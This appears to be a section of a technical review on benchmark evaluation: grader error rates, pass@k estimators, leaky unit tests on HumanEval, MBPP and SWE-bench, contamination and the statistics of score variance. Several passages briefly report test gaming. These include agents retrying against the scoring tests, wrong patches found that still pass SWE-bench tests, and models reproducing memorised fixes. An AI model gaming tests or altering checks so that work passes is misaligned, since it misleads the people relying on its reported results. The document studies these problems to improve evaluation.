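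Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as graders amount to only about two independent votes. The same problem affects audits that use a model's labels. If GPT-4o and a model-based grader make the same mistake, the audit by Huang and colleagues would count the grader's verdict as correct.

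The answers in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) are lists of three to ten facts. A language model grades each item, and the score is an F1 computed from the items it accepts. The paper compares the model's verdicts with people's on 3,313 items from 571 answers. The two sets of F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965, and the model was slightly stricter than people. The grader therefore ranks answers much as people do, but the correlation does not give its recall, because a grader that scored every answer five points lower than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

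*ListQA* also had four models grade the same answers from Claude Opus 4.6, and the scores they gave ranged from 34.5% to 36.2%. That 1.7-point range is larger than the 0.4-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 (34.6%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (35.0%) under the default grader. Comparing scores from two papers that used different graders could therefore reverse the order of the two models. Running the default grader five times on the same answers changed the scores by at most 0.17 points.

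Rejecting valid answers that differ from the reference can also change rankings. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 68,067 distinct answers to riddles in 48 languages. Exact match rejected many answers that these speakers considered valid, and it ranked the models differently. For example, one riddle from Luxembourg asks for "the black party", and the reference is "CSV". A system that wrote out the party's full name would be right but would fail exact match. Since the ranking changed, exact match must have penalised some models more than others. Nguyen and colleagues used the speakers' labels where they had them, and graded most other answers with rules and two language models validated against human judgements.

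### Errors in the reference answers

Most of these audits assume that the reference answer is correct. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o that it only had to compare each answer with the reference, not solve the problem. If the reference is wrong, a system that solves the problem loses the point, and the audit counts the grader's rejection as correct.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 481 of their questions against the Wikipedia tables behind them and found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly ambiguous wording. That is close to Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of just under 2% for GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a much higher rate, with annotation errors in 62% of a sample of text-to-SQL tasks, which ask a system to turn a question into a database query. The same study collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because either the reference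 was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

Wrong reference answers matter most for systems with high scores. If 2% of the references are wrong, a perfect system scores about 98%. Those errors could account for two of the five points missing from a score of 95%, but only a small part of the 40 missing from a score of 60%. They usually make every system fail the same tasks, so they narrow the differences between strong systems more than they create false differences. A system trained on the benchmark's answers is an exception, since it may reproduce a wrong reference and gain a point for it.

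### From error rates to a score

Let a be a system's true accuracy, r the grader's recall and f its false-positive rate. The system is right on a share a of the tasks, and the grader accepts a share r of those answers. The system is wrong on a share 1 − a, and the grader accepts a share f of those. Therefore:

observed accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × f

In the *AMA-Bench* sample, people judged 68.3% of the 300 answers correct. The grader accepted 92.7% of those and 7.4% of the rest, so the formula gives 0.683 × 0.927 + 0.317 × 0.074 = 0.657, which matches the grader's 197 acceptances. The grader rejected 15 correct answers and accepted 7 incorrect ones. These errors partly cancelled, so the score was only 2.7 points too low although the grader was wrong on 7.3% of the answers.

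The formula can also be written as f + (r − f) × a. If r and f are the same for two systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by r − f. Gupta and Joshi give the same factor for training rewards. With the MATH-500 rates above, a true lead of 10 points becomes 9.0 under the rule-based grader and 5.0 under the model-based one. The model-based grader also overstates the accuracy of systems whose true accuracy is below about 67% and understates it for those above.

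If a grader has the same recall r and the same rate f of accepting wrong answers for two systems, its errors can shrink one system's lead but cannot reverse it, provided r is larger than f. The danger is greater when these rates differ between the systems. Suppose a single agent and a multi-agent system both answer 70% of tasks correctly but write their answers in different formats. The grader accepts no wrong answers, but its recall is 0.95 for the single agent's format and 0.86 for the multi-agent system's.

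- Single agent: 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%
- Multi-agent system: 0.70 × 0.86 = 60.2%

The single agent appears to lead the multi-agent system by 6.3 points, although the two are equally accurate. The multi-agent system would need a true accuracy of 77.3% to match the single agent's measured score.

Huang and colleagues measured the recall of the grader Qwen-Math as 95% on one dataset and 86% on another, so their audit does not show that recall would differ this much between two systems answering the same questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did show that formatting can have effects this large, since one model in their study lost 30 points mainly because the grader could not extract its answers. A better grader reduces the problem. Math-Verify with the fallback from Ma and colleagues had a recall between 97.6% and 99.6% on the four mathematics datasets. If recall differed by those 2 points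 between the two formats, the false lead would be 1.4 points.

The harder the benchmark, the more a grader's false positives matter relative to its false negatives. When two systems have the same true accuracy a, the false gap between their scores is a times the difference in the grader's recall plus (1 − a) times the difference in its false-positive rate. At 95% accuracy, a nine-point difference in recall creates a gap of 8.6 points, and a ten-point difference in false-positive rate creates a gap of 0.5 points. At 30% accuracy, the same differences create gaps of 2.7 and 7 points.

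A grader tends to repeat its mistakes when a system keeps writing its answers in the same form, so averaging several runs does not remove these gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grader errors on eight attempts at the same problem, although some of this correlation may come from the problem's difficulty.

Published error rates are also a poor substitute for checking the grader on the systems being compared. Huang, Xu, Ma and their colleagues studied graders that supply rewards for training, mostly on training collections with more varied answers than GSM8K or AIME, where every answer is a number. Recall is probably higher on those two benchmarks. Researchers can measure it by having people label a random sample of each system's answers, including ones that the grader accepted. If the sample contains 200 correct answers per system, a recall of 95% has a margin of error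 of about plus or minus three points. That is precise enough to detect the nine-point difference in the example, but not a two-point difference.

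## Pass@1 for code and the quality of the unit tests

Unit tests for short programs tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, whereas rule-based graders for written answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Pass@1, the usual figure for code, depends both on these tests and on what the researchers count as one attempt.

### From attempts to pass@k and pass^k

To estimate pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* generates n programs per task (n = 200, for k up to 100) and counts the c programs that pass every test. It then calculates the fraction of all possible groups of k programs that contain at least one passing program. Generating only k programs and checking whether any passes would make the result depend heavily on luck.

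Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. For one task, therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. Its estimator counts the groups in which every attempt succeeded:

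pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If 3 of 10 attempts at a task succeed, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two failures, 3 contain two successes and 21 contain one of each.

- pass@1 = 3/10 = 0.30
- pass@2 = 1 − 21/45 = 0.53
- pass^2 = 3/45 = 0.07

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning their average over many repetitions equals the true value. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, any group of k attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all groups of k in a sample doesn't change that expected value. The same argument gives p^k for pass^k.

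Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. With ten attempts and a true success rate of 0.3, pass@2 is 0.51, but this estimate averages 0.489. Squaring the observed rate to estimate pass^2 gives an average of 0.111 instead of 0.09.

When k is 1, C(n − c, 1) / C(n, 1) is (n − c)/n, so pass@1 is c/n. Pass^1 is also c/n. A benchmark's pass@1 is the mean of c/n over its tasks, and AFlow's average over three test runs is the same calculation with n = 3.

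When k is greater than 1, the average success rate does not determine pass@k or pass^k. A system with a 50% chance of solving each task has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%. A system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@2 and pass^2 are also 50%. In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. A 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

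### What counts as one attempt

Papers use "pass@1" for at least three measurements. One is the share of tasks the model solves when it answers each task once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

Another way to measure pass@1 is to sample many answers per task with some randomness and report the mean success rate. The number of samples varies widely. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that StarCoder's developers used 200 samples for open models and 20 for models they reached through an API. The temperature setting, which controls the amount of randomness, also affects the result. For one small model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For some competing models, it reported the best result from two or three temperatures, which by itself raises the score slightly because the results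 are noisy.

In agent papers, pass@1 usually means that the system submits one final program, however many drafts it wrote first. BenchAgent Core, for example, can run Python repeatedly before it submits. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives customer-service agents a check that can send a proposed database change back up to twice before the agent commits to it, and each conversation still counts as one run. On SWE-bench Verified, some scaffolds produce several complete solutions and submit the one they rank highest. Brand and Denain (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025) therefore recommend tracking "single-trace pass@1", the score from one continuous run, because it is closer to what a user of a coding tool experiences.

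A hypothetical task shows how much these can differ. Each program the model writes has a 30% chance of being correct, and the scoring tests classify every program correctly. All of the correct programs and half of the wrong ones pass the examples in the task description.

| What the system does before submitting one program | Chance that it scores |
|---|---|
| Writes one program | 30% |
| Writes five and picks one at random | 30% |
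| Writes up to five and submits the first that passes the visible examples | 46% |
| Writes up to five and submits the first that passes the scoring tests | 83% |

A paper could label all four figures pass@1, although the last is really pass@5. The third is a fair score for the system, but it is not comparable with the score of a model that answers once.

The gap is just as wide with a real model. Codex-S, a 2021 OpenAI model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and submitted the one it had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Using the scoring tests to choose among the 100 raised the score to 77.5%.

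### Which tests the agent may see

A HumanEval prompt contains the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, often with worked examples. One prompt describes a function that adds 1 to every number in a list and includes the example that [1, 2, 3] should become [2, 3, 4]. An agent may run these examples, since any programmer given the prompt could, and it may also write its own tests. A single agent that retries until its code passes the examples is therefore a fair baseline for a multi-agent system that runs them.

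An agent system must not get any feedback from the scoring tests while it works on a problem, not even whether a draft passed or failed. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a multi-agent system for writing code, scores one final program per problem against a hidden test suite. This rules out using the scoring tests to choose among drafts, though the system can still write any number of them. On a public benchmark, "hidden" only means that the scaffold withholds the tests, because the test files are on the internet.

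In MBPP, Austin and colleagues put each task's three tests in the prompt, partly because the model would otherwise not know what to name its function. An agent that runs every test in its prompt is therefore running the tests used to score it. Researchers can avoid this by scoring with tests that were not in the prompt, or by showing the agent only one of the three. If they do neither, the MBPP score measures whether the agent can revise a program until it passes known tests.

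Retrying against the scoring tests also makes their defects distort the score more. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and 65% fail. One attempt per task gives a score of 35%, which is 5 points too high. If the system retries until something passes, the score approaches 100%, but only 30 of every 35 accepted programs, or 86%, are correct, so the score is now about 14 points too high. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion in general: if wrong programs can pass the tests, they limit the accuracy that retrying can reach, however much computing is used.

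### Audits of the HumanEval and MBPP tests

The EvalPlus project showed in 2023 that HumanEval's tests missed many incorrect programs. When it expanded the tests 80-fold, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi. The project also found that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Automatically added tests usually take their expected answers from the reference solution's output, so a faulty reference produces tests that reject correct programs.

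A program that fails only the extended tests is not necessarily wrong. MBPP+, the EvalPlus extension of MBPP, has an average of 105.4 tests per task instead of about three. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, on 250 MBPP tasks and collected the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests during training but failed the extra ones. Judged by written rules that a person had approved, 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. The others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, assumed a different convention or ran out of time.

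"About half" is a fair but rough summary of that share. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster on a limited number of tasks. The share also fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as Zhang refined the rules, since each revision excused more programs. For two other small models, the share was 45% and 63%.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests accepted during training failed the extra tests. If half of those were wrong, roughly 7% of accepted programs were wrong, and the precision of MBPP's original tests was about 93% for this model. Counting every failure on the extra tests as an error would have doubled the estimated share of wrong programs to about 15%. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, or subtler ones that even a hundred tests miss.

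The errors were concentrated in 77 of the 250 tasks, where 46% of the accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173. As with other graders, averaging several runs does not remove these errors, and they affect two systems equally only if both make the same mistakes on those tasks.

Papers that use MBPP+ should state which tests they ran. The official EvalPlus score requires a program to pass both the original tests and the extra ones, whereas Zhang used only the extra ones. The choice matters because the two sets share no tests on 313 of the 378 tasks.

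Even a thorough test suite checks little besides the output of a short function run on its own. It does not measure whether the code is readable, secure or easy to change.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Each SWE-bench task pairs a reported fault with the change by which a developer fixed it. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests, neither of which the agent has seen:

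- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass.

The task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. An agent that changes nothing fails the first set, and one that repairs the fault but breaks a neighbouring function may fail the second. The breakage may also go undetected, because the grader runs only the test files that the developer's change touched. Brand and Denain cite a study that ran the projects' full test suites and found that some accepted changes had broken other things.

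Deliberate attacks expose larger gaps in the unit tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker searched for wrong code changes that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the sample, or 18.4% when limited to a single try. These figures are the share of tasks whose tests some wrong change can pass, so they don't measure how often an ordinary agent's solutions are wrong.

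Evaluators need to prepare the environment as carefully as the tests. A project's version history can contain the developer's fix, so Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the report and blocks network access. It also tells the model not to modify the tests, because the grader restores the original ones. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests.

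Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 to test GPT-5. Omitting these tasks usually changes scores little. For example, dropping Epoch AI's 16 would move GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, though, omitting those 16 could shift a score by 3.2 points, which is more than the gap between many systems near the top.

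### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately.

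In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they covered behaviour missing from the description. For example, one SymPy task describes only one of the three separate faults that the developer's change fixed, but its tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous defects.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The 16.4% is closer to a minimum than an estimate for the whole benchmark, because this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

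Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, had estimated a lower error rate. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. Applying that proportion to all 85 tasks, they estimated that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. The estimate rose to 10% when they also applied it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved. Epoch AI still quotes a range of 5–10% based on this work. OpenAI's review used more engineers per task and covered more tasks, so its higher count is probably more accurate.

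If 82 tasks were impossible to solve without details they leave unstated, a model that neither knew nor guessed those details could score at most 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 averaged 95%, which leaves about 25 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 by guessing the details or knowing them from training.

OpenAI found direct evidence of such knowledge by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the developer's fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. While solving this task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1.

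Contamination distorts a comparison between two agent systems less when both run on the same model, because the model has memorised the same material in both cases. It still limits how far their scores can differ, and a system that makes more calls to the model has more chances to reproduce a memorised fix.

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended in February, has similar problems. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be particularly useful in agent papers because it would show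 whether one system still leads when the faulty tasks are removed.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

A change can pass every test and still be one that the people who run the project would refuse. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to measure whether they would merge it. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the checks in the first version:

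- Hidden tests check the behaviour. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that differences such as function names do not matter.
- The project's own build and style checks must succeed.
- The grader runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that passes there does not detect the fault.
- Limits on files and lines catch changes that touch more than they need to.
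- A language model reviews the quality of the code against written criteria.

The maintainer marks some of these criteria as blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In one task, agents had to route every warning in a C++ project through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the change would pass any ordinary test, but it failed a blocker because it would break if someone later altered the function.

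Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method and makes it stricter. It draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at release, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the older version. Weaker models fell much further. Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 dropped from third of eight models to sixth. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, these results do not show how much of the drop came from stricter grading.

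New criteria for thoroughness penalise superficial solutions. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. These criteria resemble the wide tests that OpenAI counted as defects, except that an agent is supposed to be able to infer the requirements from the instructions and the code. In the SymPy task, by contrast, nothing pointed to the other two faults. The maintainer and Cognition judge whether an agent could infer a requirement or would have to guess it.

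A FrontierCode score reflects both how many solutions clear the blockers and how well those solutions meet the weighted criteria, so it should not be compared with a solve rate. If half of a system's solutions clear the blockers and those solutions meet 80% of the weighted criteria on average, the system scores 40%. The published figures use each model's best reasoning setting, which slightly favours models that offer more settings.

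Outsiders cannot easily check the grader because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI labels its *FrontierCode 1.1* page "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues say their grader's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same announcement they apply the 81% figure to all misclassifications. The model that adapts the tests could hide a real fault in the code, and the model that reviews the code has the weaknesses of any model-based grader.

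Code that a project's maintainers have approved can still be wrong. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found subtle errors in the merged versions, including a security hole that they reported to the project.

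## What an average of three runs can show

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark score is only an estimate, because it varies from run to run and depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Averaging three runs reduces only the run-to-run variation.

### Two terms in the variance

Suppose a system attempts each of a benchmark's N tasks once in each of m runs, and each attempt at task i succeeds with probability p_i. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives in two steps the variance of the mean score (the square of its standard error).

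1. Hold the tasks fixed. One attempt at task i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the average of m attempts has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m. The mean score averages N such results, which gives it a variance of E[p(1 − p)]/(Nm), where E stands for the average over tasks.
2. Let the tasks vary. If the N tasks are a random draw from a larger population, the average of their success probabilities has variance Var(p)/N, however often the system attempts each one.

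Adding the two gives:

variance of the mean score = Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(Nm)

The number of runs, m, appears only in the second term, so more runs shrink that term but leave the first unchanged. With a single run, the two terms always add up to a(1 − a)/N, where a is the system's average accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(p) is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. In that case, the standard error is 25% smaller with three runs than with one, and would be 42% smaller with infinitely many.

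Lowering the model's temperature to zero does not solve this problem. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with evenly spread success probabilities. At temperature zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The second term disappears, but Var(p) triples to 1/4. The error is then as large as that of a single run at the old temperature, and averaging several runs can no longer reduce it.

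Researchers also cannot treat every attempt as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The mean is 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Pooling the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives the same mean but a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. More attempts at each task would shrink the pooled standard error towards zero, even though the benchmark would still have only 20 tasks.

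### Which error matters

The second term is enough when a claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. A developer can use it to check whether an update has lowered the score on a fixed test set, and a reader can use it to judge whether a rerun might reverse the order of two leaderboard entries. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) adds the case in which the tasks themselves are the goal, such as important open problems.

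A claim that a multi-agent design is better at mathematics or programming also covers untested tasks, so its uncertainty depends on both the choice of test tasks and the randomness between runs. The spread across repeated runs reflects only the randomness, because every run uses the same tasks. Fu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

The first term also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger set. The AFlow convention uses the hardest MATH problems from four subjects, so at best they represent other hard problems in those subjects, however many runs are averaged.

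### Three benchmarks worked through

Fu and colleagues publish the number of tasks each system solved in each run, which is enough to estimate both errors. On MATH, their single agent solved 267, 270 and 275 of 400 problems, and debate solved 277, 267 and 277. The means are 67.67% and 68.42%, a lead of 0.75 points for debate. The run-to-run spreads are 1.01 and 1.44 points. The standard error of the difference, counting only variation between runs, is therefore:

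√((1.01² + 1.44²)/3) = 1.02 points

Debate's lead over the single agent is smaller than its standard error. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side of the measured lead, from about 2 points in the single agent's favour to 3.6 points in debate's favour.

Task sampling widens the interval further. For one run, an accuracy of 67.67% on 400 tasks has a total standard error of √(0.6767 × 0.3233/400), or 2.34 points. The standard error from variation between runs is 1.01 points. Because variances add, the task-sampling error is √(2.34² − 1.01²), or 2.1 points. The table repeats the calculation for two other benchmarks. Its last column treats the two systems' results as unrelated, which makes the error larger than necessary.

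| Benchmark | Single agent, three runs | Debate, three runs | Debate's lead | Standard error, runs only | Standard error, runs and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (400 tasks) | 267, 270, 275 | 277, 267, 277 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| AIME (30 tasks) | 14, 15, 15 | 8, 9, 8 | −21.1 | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| HumanEval (131 tasks) | 111, 112, 111 | 123, 124, 125 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The run-to-run spread can be misleading on a small benchmark such as AIME. The single agent's score of 48.9% has a spread of only 1.9 points, but its task-sampling error is about 9 points, so another 30 problems of the same difficulty could easily have given 40% or 58%. The single agent is clearly ahead of debate on these 30 problems, by 13 standard errors, but its lead for competition problems in general is only 1.75 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

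Debate's 9.7-point gain on HumanEval stands out even with three runs. It is 19 standard errors with the tasks held fixed, and 2.7 when task sampling is included. The second figure still warrants some caution because this is one of 60 comparisons with the single agent (six multi-agent systems on ten benchmarks). If no system differed from the single agent, about three of the 60 would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and a gap of 2.7 standard errors or more would occur about once in 130 comparisons.

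### What three values say about spread

Papers often report a result such as "67.67 ± 1.01", where the second number is the standard deviation of the three runs. Readers can easily mistake this for a margin of error on the mean. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, gives the 95% interval from m runs as the mean plus or minus t × s/√m, where s is the observed standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the interval extends about 2.5 observed standard deviations either side of the mean. For the single agent on MATH, the interval is 65.2% to 70.2%.

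The standard deviation is even less certain than the mean. If σ is the true run-to-run standard deviation and s is its estimate from m runs, (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, this ratio lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases, so the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 0.52s to 6.29s.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the observed one | 95% interval for the mean, in observed standard deviations |
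|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | ±2.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | ±1.24 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.04 | ±0.84 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | ±0.72 |

A very small spread across three runs is weak evidence that a system is consistent. The single agent of Fu and colleagues solved 233, 234 and 234 of 341 MBPP tasks, a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, but the true standard deviation could be as high as 1.1 points. Roig ran most models eight times and still put the uncertainty of each standard deviation at about 27%. The same rule of thumb, 1/√(2(m − 1)) for m runs, gives 50% for three.

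These intervals assume that run scores are independent and normally distributed. Normality seems a reasonable assumption for large benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested it on 12 groups of ten runs on SWE-bench Verified and found a significant departure in only one group, although ten runs are too few to reveal a modest departure.

It is harder to guarantee that runs are independent when a company hosts the model and can change it between them. On GSM8K, five of the seven systems tested by Fu and colleagues scored lowest in the third run. By chance, at least five would score lowest in the same run about one time in seven, so the result proves little, but a temporary change in the model would produce the same pattern.

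Researchers can estimate the run-to-run spread much better if they keep the result of every attempt, not only the totals. If a system solves a task in c of m attempts, then c(m − c)/(m(m − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of solving that task. With three runs, this equals 1/3 for a task with mixed results and 0 for a task solved every time or never. Suppose 60 of 400 tasks have mixed results. The average of p(1 − p) is 60/400 × 1/3 = 0.05, and the run-to-run spread is √(0.05/400), or 1.1 points. The estimate is good to within about 12% because it uses 400 tasks instead of three totals. It would miss a disturbance that affected a whole run, since it treats the tasks within a run as independent.

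### Comparing task by task

The last column of the worked table overstates the error because two systems tested on the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard. A set of unusually easy problems raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison uses this. The researcher subtracts one system's mean score from the other's on each task, then divides the standard deviation of these N differences by √N to get the standard error. In terms of the two sources of error, for systems A and B:

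variance of the difference = Var(p_A − p_B)/N + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/(Nm)

Pairing reduces the first term but leaves the second alone, because luck on one system's attempt has no connection with luck on the other's. If p_A and p_B have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the task-sampling variance of the difference. (Miller puts the reduction at a third, but the variances and correlation in the example give a half.)

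Extra runs usually help more when comparing two systems than when measuring one. For a single system on MATH, the task-sampling error was twice the run-to-run spread, so further runs would have helped little. Wang measured both components for many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, run-to-run variation typically exceeds task-sampling error. On a 500-problem selection from MATH, the task-sampling error was usually less than half as large as the run-to-run variation. Averaging several runs can then make the comparison considerably more precise.

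Wang's figures for HumanEval show how the two methods combine. For two typical models at about 50% accuracy, the difference needed to reach the 5% threshold is:

- 11 points with one run each and no pairing
- 8 points with either pairing or averaging over many runs
- 2 to 4 points with both

A paired comparison requires knowing which tasks each system solved, not just how many. The simplest version, the sign test, ignores every task on which the two systems had the same result and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly. In the first AIME run, the single agent solved 14 problems and debate solved 8. If the single agent solved all of debate's 8, the remaining tasks split 6 to 0 and the probability is 3%. If the two systems solved only 4 problems in common, the split is 10 to 4 and the probability is 18%, so the same totals could pass or fail the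 test.

On HumanEval, the totals alone are enough to show that debate's lead over the single agent is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first run, the single agent failed 20 tasks and debate failed 8. If they had no failures in common, two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven 3.6% of the time. Any shared failures would lower that probability.

AFlow led self-consistency by only four problems on the same 131 tasks. In a single run, the strongest evidence a lead of four could give is a 4 to 0 split, meaning AFlow alone solved four problems and self-consistency alone solved none. Four fair coin flips would all land the same way 12.5% of the time. On any benchmark, a single-run lead must be at least six problems to pass this sign test at the 5% level. Both systems' scores are averages over three tests, so the sign test does not strictly apply, but the example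 shows that a four-problem lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Questions that come in groups

The variance formula treats tasks as independent draws, but many benchmarks contain related tasks. DROP has several questions about each passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, accounts for correlation between results within a group. On 9,622 DROP questions about 588 passages, it raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

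The correction is smaller for a random subset, because fewer of its questions share a passage. The extra variance falls in proportion to the share of questions kept. For a random 800 of those 9,622 questions, the corrected standard error would be about 1.3 times the uncorrected one, compared with three times for the full set.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, directly measured how much less precise a mean score becomes when problems share a source. The paper tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. The mean score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates.

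The usual formula for this effect multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (v − 1)ρ), where v is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Here ρ was 0.74, so ten tasks per template should raise the error by a factor of 2.8. The measured factor was higher, about 3.5, because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The comparison sample of 100 templates used a large part of the supply, so it varied less than the formula predicts.

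SWE-bench Verified is a milder case. For a typical system, the project accounts for only about 3.4% of the variation in results, but this still matters if a reader wants to generalise to other Python projects. If its 12 projects had equal shares of about 42 tasks each, the formula would give a factor of about 1.5. The real shares are unequal, which raises the factor. Correcting for such grouping is difficult when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole projects to get 95% intervals for 40 tasks from two projects, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time.

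### Small benchmarks

Most of these calculations take the mean score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, had the same problem.

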